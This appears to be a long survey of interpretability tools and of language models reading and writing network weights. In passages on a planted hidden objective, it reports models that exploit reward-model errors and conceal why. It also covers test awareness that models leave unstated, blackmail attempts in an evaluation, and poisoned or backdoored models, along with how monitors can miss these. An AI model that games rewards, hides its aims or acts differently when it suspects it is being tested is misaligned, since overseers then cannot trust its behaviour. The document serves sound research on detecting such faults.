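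In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from a practical test, which was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes. A linear probe is a single weighted sum of activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probes did better, especially on prompts unlike the ones used for fitting, and the team moved much of its effort elsewhere. This is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders when researchers know what they are looking for and have labels. It is weaker evidence about searching for concepts nobody has thought to label, which a probe can't do. (If Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers may be able to do some of that searching without an autoencoder.)

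### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show which ones led to the answer. For one prompt and one output token, an attribution graph shows the features involved as points joined by arrows. To make one, researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from features, then use gradients to calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

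The nine-number network needs no substitute, so its graphs are easy to draw. When both inputs are 1, the arrow from h1 to the output contributes +2 and the arrow from h2 contributes −2. When only one input is 1, h2 is zero and has no arrow. Someone who saw only the second graph would conclude that the network outputs the number of active inputs, which is true in that case but not for every input. Each attribution graph covers only one input, so researchers need many graphs, or experiments on other prompts, to find the general rule.

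Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs covered only a small part of what the model was doing. Whatever the substitute fails to reproduce appears in the graph as unexplained error. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to the earlier word, which on some prompts is the main thing to explain.

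### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in English. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation vector, the list of activations at one token in one layer, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from those paragraphs alone.

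Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published the method at Anthropic in May 2026. They train both models to reduce the same loss:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original vector, z is the text, R(z) is the rebuilt vector, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences. The reconstructor can learn from the gradient of this loss in the ordinary way, but the gradient can't pass through the separate words that the verbaliser outputs, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

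The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without special preparation, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries of the original passages written by Claude Opus 4.5, which had been instructed to guess what a language model would be attending to.

They report success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the error from always guessing the average vector. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions gave 0.15, the fraction would be 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The summaries alone brought the fraction to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8, so 20–40% of the variation in the vectors is still missing from the text.

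#### Changing the rhyme

The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this plan affected the verse, the researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions, subtracted one result from the other to get a direction from rabbit to mouse, and added this direction to the model's activations at the line break.

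The change worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activations outright with the reconstruction of the edited text didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6 at all.

The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the direction might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for a random odd number but included a reward formula that favoured even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and added the resulting direction at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. This is better evidence that the text captured something the model was using, although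 the behaviour was fragile and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

#### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote in English, late at night, about feeling desperate and drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

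They examined five such transcripts, each with a different language, and found the same early references to the language of the eventual reply. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so they suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for signs of a user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

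This is one of the best results so far from reading activations, because it led people to a fault they could confirm without trusting the tool. It doesn't prove that every description was accurate, but a hypothesis can be useful even if some of the evidence behind it is wrong.

### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The descriptions contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* puts the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 descriptions at 64% for a passage's theme, 28% for people and other named things, and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because those claims are more often true.

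These figures concern the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. Researchers most want to know what the model is planning or suspects, but there is no text to check claims about that against.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the vector. For example, a verbaliser could always write "baking" for passages about dogs and "dogs" for passages about baking. If the reconstructor had learned the same swap, it could rebuild every vector perfectly from false descriptions.

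*How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one prepared with ordinary summaries and the other with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although an AI judge found 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims implausible. Only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims were plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, even though its reconstructions had improved.

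One likely reason is that both autoencoders usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder trained to describe only the end of the passage still reached 0.67. A high score may therefore mostly reflect what the model has just read and be weak evidence about any reasoning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar result by Slava Chalnev, who independently invented much the same method. His descriptions identified the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same vectors.

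Researchers are trying to reduce false claims in natural-language descriptions of activations. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reward a description for matching the whole range of activations that would fit it, instead of a single vector, and report that this curbs the growth of false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims and improved results on auditing tasks by using several layers and positions together. They also found that long training can make some auditing results worse, so developers can't choose the best autoencoder by its reconstruction score alone.

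The Anthropic autoencoders also take a lot of compute. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation vector, so it is impractical to use them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a much cheaper way to get words from activations, the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. (The vocabulary consists of tokens, so some of the "words" are fragments.)

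The lens uses gradients, as training does, but they measure how a model's final activations change with its activations in an earlier layer. Suppose that raising one activation slightly raises the score for "spider" at a rate of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another. The average rate is 2. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the main paper on the method, takes such averages over 1,000 prompts and over all later positions in each. This removes effects peculiar to one prompt. The result is a matrix J for each layer, and the reading is

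word scores = W × norm(J × h)

where h is the activation vector, "norm" rescales the result, and W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for words. The output is a ranked list of words.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation vector lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two amounts, which changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with one unstated step, chosen swaps produced the corresponding answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

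Swapping the direction for "spider" may have changed the answer directly, because that direction may already have contained some "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the animals worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers, as expected if the model works out the animal first. The lens also shows the steps of arithmetic in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

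#### The J-space and the rest

The researchers use the name J-space for the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can describe. They compare it to a global workspace, which in one theory of human consciousness is a store of information that many parts of the brain can use. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) said the findings would add to the debate on machine consciousness, but the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

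The small size of the J-space limits how much people can read from it. About 25 of its directions are active at a time, and they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Much of the model's computation happens outside the J-space. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

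The J-space contains some of the information the model uses to answer questions and combine facts, but more routine processing can bypass it. A harmful behaviour that training had made routine might bypass it too, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges. The lens also has trouble with concepts that have no one-word name, doesn't show how the listed words are related, and reads almost nothing in the first third of the layers.

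*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside reviewer, concludes that the lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. The reviewer's group reproduced several of the paper's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to compute the averages. One commenter had tested the lens on a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counted words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the minimum the commenter had set in advance.

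### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test how much these tools help by planting a fault in a model and asking investigators who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training, by exploiting their errors. The model first learned about 52 such errors from invented documents, including higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores for answers that advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal why it behaved that way.

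Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. The three teams succeeded in large part by searching the training data, which contained the invented documents. A developer looking for a fault that arose by accident might have no such documents to find.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with an AI agent as the investigator and no access to the training data. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the objective in 12–15% of attempts, while those without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known biases of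 reward models.

The improvement is large, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time on a model that did have a hidden objective. In Nanda's terms, finding nothing would be weak evidence against deception. With a 15% chance of success and the invented numbers used earlier, it would lower the chance of deception only from 10% to 8.7%. If attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 72–80% of the time, but someone would have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

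The verbaliser may also have based its successful descriptions partly on its training, rather than only on the activations it was given. It starts as a copy of the model under investigation, so it has learned from the same invented documents. If so, an auditor could still use the descriptions as leads, but they would be weaker evidence that the objective was active at that moment. The choice of layer mattered too. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the reward models behind them.

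The Jacobian lens gave a simpler signal on the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of replies, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared there for a comparison model without the objective. But the researchers knew which words to count, and an investigator who didn't would have had to notice them among many others. The outside reviewer was impressed but warned that such narrow training may make its subject unusually prominent in a model's activations.

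### Test awareness that models don't mention

Tests of Sonnet 4.5 showed that a model may behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. It may write that it could be in a test, or represent that possibility only in its activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's replies and counted the reply as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. A language model did the grading and agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 examples. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was test-aware in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, although it never said so. It was also test-aware on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

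These figures aren't probabilities that the model "believes" it is in a test. Checking more tokens would raise them, and on one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. The researchers therefore checked whether the measure rises and falls when it should. It rose when they added to the activations a direction associated with testing, and fell when they subtracted it. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to look like ordinary requests, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab.

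Anthropic's researchers ran the same checks with the Jacobian lens, using the words "fictional" and "simulation", and got similar results. The lens also gave a higher score to a position the autoencoder had flagged than to one it hadn't about 85% of the time.

To find out whether test awareness affects behaviour, researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario" from Sonnet 4.5 during the blackmail test. Written references to a test fell from 71% of runs to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. A reviewer suggests that removing these directions simply makes it harder for the model to write the words, and that a model that hasn't written that it is in a test may reason differently afterwards. Either way, the original result of 0 out of 180 made the model look safer than it was. But it still declined to blackmail in 93% of the altered runs, so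 test awareness was not the only reason for its good behaviour.

### Checking whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it describes the computation that produced that output. Researchers have no known correct explanation to compare it with, so they combine indirect checks. They change the activation that the explanation refers to, see whether the output changes as predicted, and compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size. They also check whether methods that are likely to make different mistakes agree.

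In one of Anthropic's cases, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the calculator's reply. The text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to hide it.

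In the Russian case, the tools gave different results. An AI investigator used the Jacobian lens on the same transcript, at a single layer, and found no specifically Russian words before "vodka". The lens may have missed an existing representation, or the verbaliser may have added details that weren't in the activations. The faulty training data support the general explanation but can't show what was in the activations at those tokens.

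A common check for circuits, which Gao and colleagues used on their sparse models, is to run the circuit without the rest of the network. Several circuits can pass. Suppose a network contains both of the small networks from earlier, the one that adds its inputs and the one that takes their difference, and averages their outputs:

output = ½(h1 − 2·h2) + ½(g1 + g2)

If any output above 0.25 counts as a "yes", the circuit that remains when g1 and g2 are switched off gives the right answer in all four cases. So does the circuit that remains when h1 and h2 are switched off instead. One researcher could report that the network counts its inputs and another that it compares them, and each would have a circuit that passes this test. But the two circuits give different answers when both inputs are 0.5.

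Stricter checks would help here. Either circuit alone produces only half the full output, and removing either one leaves every answer unchanged, which suggests that another mechanism does the same job. But more than one explanation can pass stricter checks. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively through small networks that compute logical functions. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed tests based on changing the activations. Nobody can search a large model exhaustively, so finding one circuit that passes doesn't show that it is the only one.

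### The state of the tools in late 2026

Researchers have no agreed standard for judging explanations, so Barez and colleagues propose judging them on five dimensions. They are unsure whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for detecting the most serious failures. The open problems they list include incomplete explanations, methods that don't scale to larger models, and models designed to mislead the tools.

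| What someone wants to read | What is possible now |
|---|---|
| Whether a known concept is present | Often possible with a linear probe, given labelled examples |
| The general theme of an activation | Often possible; 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes were accurate |
| Specific details in an activation | Unreliable; about a quarter of such claims were accurate |
| An unstated step in a short chain of reasoning | Often possible if the step has a one-word name |
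| The main steps behind one answer | Satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts tried with attribution graphs |
| Whether a model is more test-aware in one setting than another | Possible as a comparison, but not as a probability |
| A planted objective, without the training data | Found in 12–15% of attempts |
| The complete algorithm of a large model | Not possible |
| Proof that a model has no hidden objective | Not possible |

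## Reverse engineering, from compiled software to network weights

Software engineers often have to work out what a program does from its machine code because they don't have the source code. They have decades of practice, so some interpretability researchers treat this work as a precedent for understanding neural networks. In both cases, someone has a complete list of numbers that determines what a computer does and wants an explanation that people can follow. How useful the precedent is depends on how closely weights resemble machine code, and several experiments in November 2026 tested this resemblance.

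### Reading a program without its source

Suppose a library charges 25 cents for each day after the first 14 that someone keeps a book. In the programming language C, a programmer could write the rule like this:

```
int late_fee(int days) {
    if (days > 14) return 25 * (days - 14);
    return 0;
}
```

A compiler turns this into instructions for a processor. On an ordinary desktop computer the result might be:

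| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| cmp edi, 14 | Compare the input with 14 |
| jle zero | If it is 14 or less, jump to "zero" |
| lea eax, [rdi-14] | Subtract 14 from the input |
| imul eax, eax, 25 | Multiply by 25 |
| ret | Return the result |
| zero: xor eax, eax | Set the result to 0 |
| ret | Return the result |

The file contains only bytes, so the first step is disassembly, which translates the bytes into instructions. Processor makers publish manuals that list what each pattern of bytes does. The bytes 83 FF 0E are the first instruction in the table. A disassembler that started one byte late would read FF 0E, which subtracts one from a number in memory, so it has to find where instructions begin, mainly by starting at the program's entry point and following the jumps.

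The jumps also reveal the program's control flow, or the order in which its parts can run. Here one jump separates two branches, which is how compilers usually translate an "if". A jump backwards usually means a loop. Calls and returns show where functions begin and end. Even the types of the data leave traces: "jle" is for numbers that may be negative, and the compiler would have chosen a different instruction for numbers that can't be. A decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like C, combines these clues and prints:

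```
int sub_401120(int a1) {
    if (a1 <= 14) return 0;
    return 25 * (a1 - 14);
}
```

This function does exactly what the original did, but its name is now its address in memory, and it contains no reference to days or fees. To name it, a reverse engineer looks at the rest of the program. If the program subtracts one date from another, passes the result to this function and prints the answer after the words "Amount owed", then "late fee" is a good guess. The engineer can check this guess by running the program with inputs of 13, 14 and 15 and seeing whether it returns 0, 0 and 25.

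Compilation removes names and comments, and it can also obscure a program's structure, because compilers often copy a short function into every place that uses it. But reverse engineers still have a lot to work with. The instruction set has a manual, the processor works in discrete steps, and most programs still consist of separate functions. Reverse engineers also rely heavily on the text of a program's messages and the names of the operating system functions it calls.

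### Months for a worm, years for a game

Even with this help, the work is slow. A Belarusian security company found the computer worm Stuxnet in June 2010. By August, researchers at the security company Symantec knew that it altered the programs on Siemens industrial controllers, but not what machinery those controllers ran. The code checked for two unexplained numbers. In November, a Dutch specialist in industrial networks helped the researchers recognise the numbers as identifiers for two makes of frequency converter, a device that sets a motor's speed. The worm waited until the motors were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, then changed the frequency at intervals to 1,410, 2 and 1,064 hertz. Other analysts matched these figures to the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran.

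Analysts could determine from the code, to the hertz, what Stuxnet did to those frequencies, but it took someone who knew about the equipment to explain what the two numbers meant.

Fans of the 1998 video game *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* set a stricter goal of writing C code that compiles into a byte-for-byte copy of the game. They finished in November 2021, after about two years. The matching bytes prove that the new code is equivalent to the old, so nobody has to test it on inputs, but they don't show whether the fans chose the right names, because compiling removes names.

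Such an exact test suits AI systems well because an agent can propose C code for a function, compile it, compare the bytes and try again until they match. Hobbyists have been using coding agents this way on other old games since late 2025. Language models can also suggest names and types, which used to take human judgement. Those suggestions need a separate check because code with a wrong name still compiles.

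### Olah's comparison

Chris Olah of Anthropic compared neural networks to compiled programs in a 2022 essay. He likened the weights to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the computer's memory, and features to variables. He argued that nobody can understand a program or a network by considering every possible input, so a reverse engineer of either has to find the variables and work out what each one holds.

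The comparison works perfectly for some networks. The library's rule fits in a single ReLU unit:

fee = 25 × max(0, days − 14)

Anyone who knows what a ReLU does can read the rule from this unit's weights as easily as from the machine code. Tracr, a 2023 compiler, automates this kind of translation by turning programs in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer.

But a network could also compute the fee with two units:

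fee = 25 × max(0, days) + 25 × max(0, 14 − days) − 350

After 10 days this gives 250 + 100 − 350 = 0, and after 20 days it gives 500 + 0 − 350 = 150, both correct. The second unit holds the number of days left before the book is due, which the original program never calculates. If gradient descent had produced these weights, there would be no original program to recover. Training would probably have spread the calculation over more units and produced weights such as 24.7 rather than round numbers.

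A trained network's weights were never compiled from source code. The network's architecture is as well documented as any processor's, but the weights lack some clues that compiled software keeps, such as readable messages and signs of where one function ends and another begins.

The comparison still holds, because a decompiler doesn't recover the author's source code either. It produces an equivalent program that people can read, and a trained network might have one too, even though nobody wrote it. Researchers found one for the networks that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. It is unclear how often a short, readable equivalent exists and whether anyone can find it.

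### Programs that language models compile into weights

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra can read and write the weights of small networks directly. In their most striking example, Astra wrote a network that plays a simplified version of Breakout, the arcade game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Astra had the game's rules and source code but no tools, and wrote all the weights in a single reply. The network averaged 517 points, while a network of the same shape that the team trained for 500 million steps averaged 25.

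The next day, a team at the Alan Turing Institute in London began a three-day attempt to reproduce the results. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had Astra write three more Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. They suspect that the trained network was a weak baseline, since other researchers have reported a score of 679 for a trained network, though possibly in a different set-up. To test whether Astra was remembering a network it had seen, they asked it to write networks for versions of Breakout that exist nowhere else, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The new networks averaged 515 on both, while the network for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on either.

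Astra's Breakout network looks very different from a trained one. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Many of the weights are in the hundreds, so its later units are either fully on or fully off.

The Turing team then asked two models, Astra itself and Claude Opus 5.5, to translate the network back into Python. The team let the models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Each finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested. Both models gave the same account of how the network plays: a pair of units registers the ball's direction, another four work out in which column it will come down, and the second layer sends the paddle to that column. The network ignores the bricks. This matches the plan Astra had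 described when it wrote the weights. The models succeeded even when the team told them nothing about the game, and Opus 5.5 still recognised the ball and the paddle.

In software terms, this is a complete decompilation that even recovers the names. It worked because Astra had first designed a program and then compiled it by hand. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) reports the same pattern on 20 games that had never been public. When language models could design their own networks for these games, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls the results "programs in network form". They behaved differently from trained networks. In a fixed architecture, adding random noise to the written weights, no larger than the first step of a standard training method, destroyed most of their ability.

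Writing weights works much less well when nobody knows a program for the task. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its three attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same shape gives 97%. Astra couldn't write down in advance whatever makes the trained network so much more accurate, so it is hard to think of that network as the compiled version of a program someone might have written.

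### What the models read in trained networks

Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of four networks that had learned to play games from experience, and it named the right game for each. Goworek and colleagues repeated this test three times per network with both Astra and Opus 5.5, and the models were right every time. When the team shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance, so they must have got the answer from the weights.

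They didn't need to read far into the weights, though. The input to these networks is a 10 by 10 grid of cells, with separate labelled inputs for the player, moving objects, targets and obstacles. A cell that is always empty during training has no effect on the output, so its weights stay at their small starting values. The first layer therefore roughly maps where things appeared. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) plotted the size of these weights with three lines of code. Breakout's paddle along the bottom row and the corridors of Pac-Man's maze are visible in the resulting pictures.

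To test how well Astra could recover a game's map and its rules separately, the Turing team trained networks on three games of its own. One is a version of Whac-A-Mole with nine holes, where the player hits a mole by standing on its hole and choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier network with less training had used only six of the holes, and Astra identified exactly those six. But Astra thought the player collected a mole by stepping on it, and mistook the hitting action for one the player avoids. In another game, the player is an asteroid dodging shots from a spaceship. Astra described the movement almost perfectly but missed that the ship fires the shots, and it called the game Frogger.

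In software, this would be like recovering a program's data without its instructions. An auditor would mostly want to know about the instructions.

#### A poisoned language model

Goworek and colleagues also ran a test closer to a real audit. They trained a language model with 190 million parameters on text that included poisoned examples, which made it produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They then gave Astra the weights of this model and of a clean one as plain text, told it that one was poisoned, and didn't let it run any code. Astra picked the poisoned model in all 10 runs.

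All ten runs used the same two models, and Astra gave the same evidence each time, so the result is closer to one success repeated ten times than to ten separate successes. Astra correctly noted that a few rare tokens had trained weights in the poisoned model but looked untouched in the clean one. It took these tokens to be the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which the team had drawn from the whole vocabulary. Astra never found the keyword or worked out what the model would do.

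Astra did worse when the poisoning left fainter traces. It was right in 7 of 10 runs on a model that the team had poisoned with a little extra training at the end, but guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. The team also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Given one harmless adapter and one that made a model lie or run a scam, Astra picked the harmful one in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. Astra did no better than chance with adapters that made a model misbehave only after a keyword.

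#### Right structure, wrong names

Reverse engineers can recover a function exactly and still give it the wrong name. Ahmed (2026) found in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that Claude Opus 5.5 makes this kind of mistake with trained networks. Ahmed trained small networks to classify images and gave their roughly 125,000 weights as text to Opus 5.5, which had no tools. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs in ten classes. In the usual numbering, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Opus 5.5 recognised the dataset, and the weights contained a clear split between those two groups.

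Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network just as accurate. In a single run, Opus 5.5 found the split in its new place, so it was reading the weights, but it still named the classes by the usual numbering. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all nine wrong, mistaking the automobile and the truck for a deer and a horse. In another session, with the usual numbering, it wrote that the weights reveal which outputs pair up but not which member of a pair is which.

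Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake with a network that sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It again got the structure right, tracing a feature for dark green to output 4, which stood for trees. But it called that output "frog" because it had decided that the images were animals from CIFAR-10, a familiar dataset.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) found the same tendency in a larger set of tests, with grading rules fixed in advance. Kundu trained networks on four standard control problems, including the moon-landing game LunarLander, and padded their inputs and outputs to give them all the same shape. That shape, eight inputs and four outputs, happened to be the normal one for LunarLander. Opus 5.5 answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, usually because of the shape alone, although only 7 of the 28 were on the LunarLander network.

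 Asked what language three small text models had learned from, Opus 5.5 said "English" in all 15 runs, although one had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Roman letters. (In the original study, Astra had named the language correctly in all six attempts.)

In the same 15 runs, Opus 5.5 also had to find each model's induction head, the part that continues earlier patterns. Its list included the right one every time, which is one of the best results on trained networks. Opus 5.5 could do calculations on the weights but could not run the model. It found the heads by multiplying weight matrices, a method that interpretability researchers had already published. Decompilers do something similar when they recognise a standard library function from its pattern of bytes. Where training repeatedly produces the same part, researchers can learn its pattern once and look for it in other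 networks.

### When a calculator matters more than the weights

A human reverse engineer would not work without a computer, so tests that forbid tools may underestimate what models can do. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) points out that the MIT study combined two questions: what a model can do by looking at raw weights, and what it can do with code.

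Liu and Yang (2026) tested them separately in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained networks on simulated patients to predict death after a type of brain haemorrhage, and planted a relationship in the data for Astra to find. In some networks, for example, the risk rose once a certain laboratory value passed 6. Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, its results varied widely from run to run, and it found one kind of relationship in only one of three attempts.

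Astra succeeded in all 39 runs in which it had a tool for running calculations, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. In some of these runs, it couldn't see the weights and could only query the network's prediction for a given patient.

Liu and Yang found no measurable benefit from access to these networks' weights. But each network had only 20 inputs, and its predictions changed smoothly, so a modest number of well-chosen questions could reveal its behaviour. The poisoned language model behaves normally until someone types the keyword, which an auditor who could only ask questions would have to guess. Reading the weights would be most valuable in that case, but Astra failed at it. However, Goworek and colleagues didn't let Astra use code, so their test doesn't show how well it would have done with the tools a reverse engineer would expect.

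### Repairs that need little reading

People who modify software often understand very little of it. To disable a password check, someone may need to change only one jump instruction. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a comparable task with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model that tends to repeat itself until it reaches its length limit. Astra could analyse the weights with code and run the model on a limited number of practice problems. It traced the repetition to one direction in the activations of two layers and changed 0.016% of the weights to remove it. Qwen's score on 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

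Kundu gave the same model to Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% in a different way. It changed 6,144 weights at the output, making the choice of words more random and altering how likely the model was to write "Wait" or end its reasoning. Before either edit, every answer the model finished had been correct, so neither edit had to improve its mathematics. Since two unrelated edits fixed the same fault, a successful repair is weak evidence that whoever made it had found the mechanism behind the fault.

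Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, compare these abilities on 42 tasks, with networks that range from about 2,000 parameters to 7 billion. Agents can do calculations on the weights, but the benchmark limits or forbids running the network and gives a score of zero to any run that appears to break the rules. Scores range from 0 to 1:

| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
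| Writing a network from nothing | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Reading what a network does or learned | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing a faulty network | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Telling an impossible repair from a hard one | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four of the thirteen repair tasks, so its repair score isn't fully comparable. Both models did well at writing and reading, but mostly with small networks. To tell an impossible repair from a hard one, an agent has to judge whether the model's ability is blocked or never existed. Opus 5.5 did about as well as random guessing on this, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what a model could do without the obstacle.

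Some of these results may already be out of date. Downes (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, quotes tests from late November in which Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than Opus 5.5. But *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) reports no case in which a language model found something in trained weights that a simple statistic had missed. In one of its tests, the models had to find and silence an input that leaked the answer. A one-line calculation found the leak in 6 of 11 networks, and the models succeeded on the same 6.

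### Networks trained to read weights

General-purpose language models were not trained specifically for this skill. Researchers can also train a network for the task, giving it the weights of other networks as input. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this field, which began well before the MIT study.

In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) trained 60,000 image networks, each to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object, and then trained another model to identify from the weights which kind each network recognised. At first this model mostly memorised its training examples. It improved greatly when Atkinson added up to 400 copies of each network with the units reordered, which changes the weights but not the function. Its first guess was then right for 71.3% of the networks it hadn't seen.

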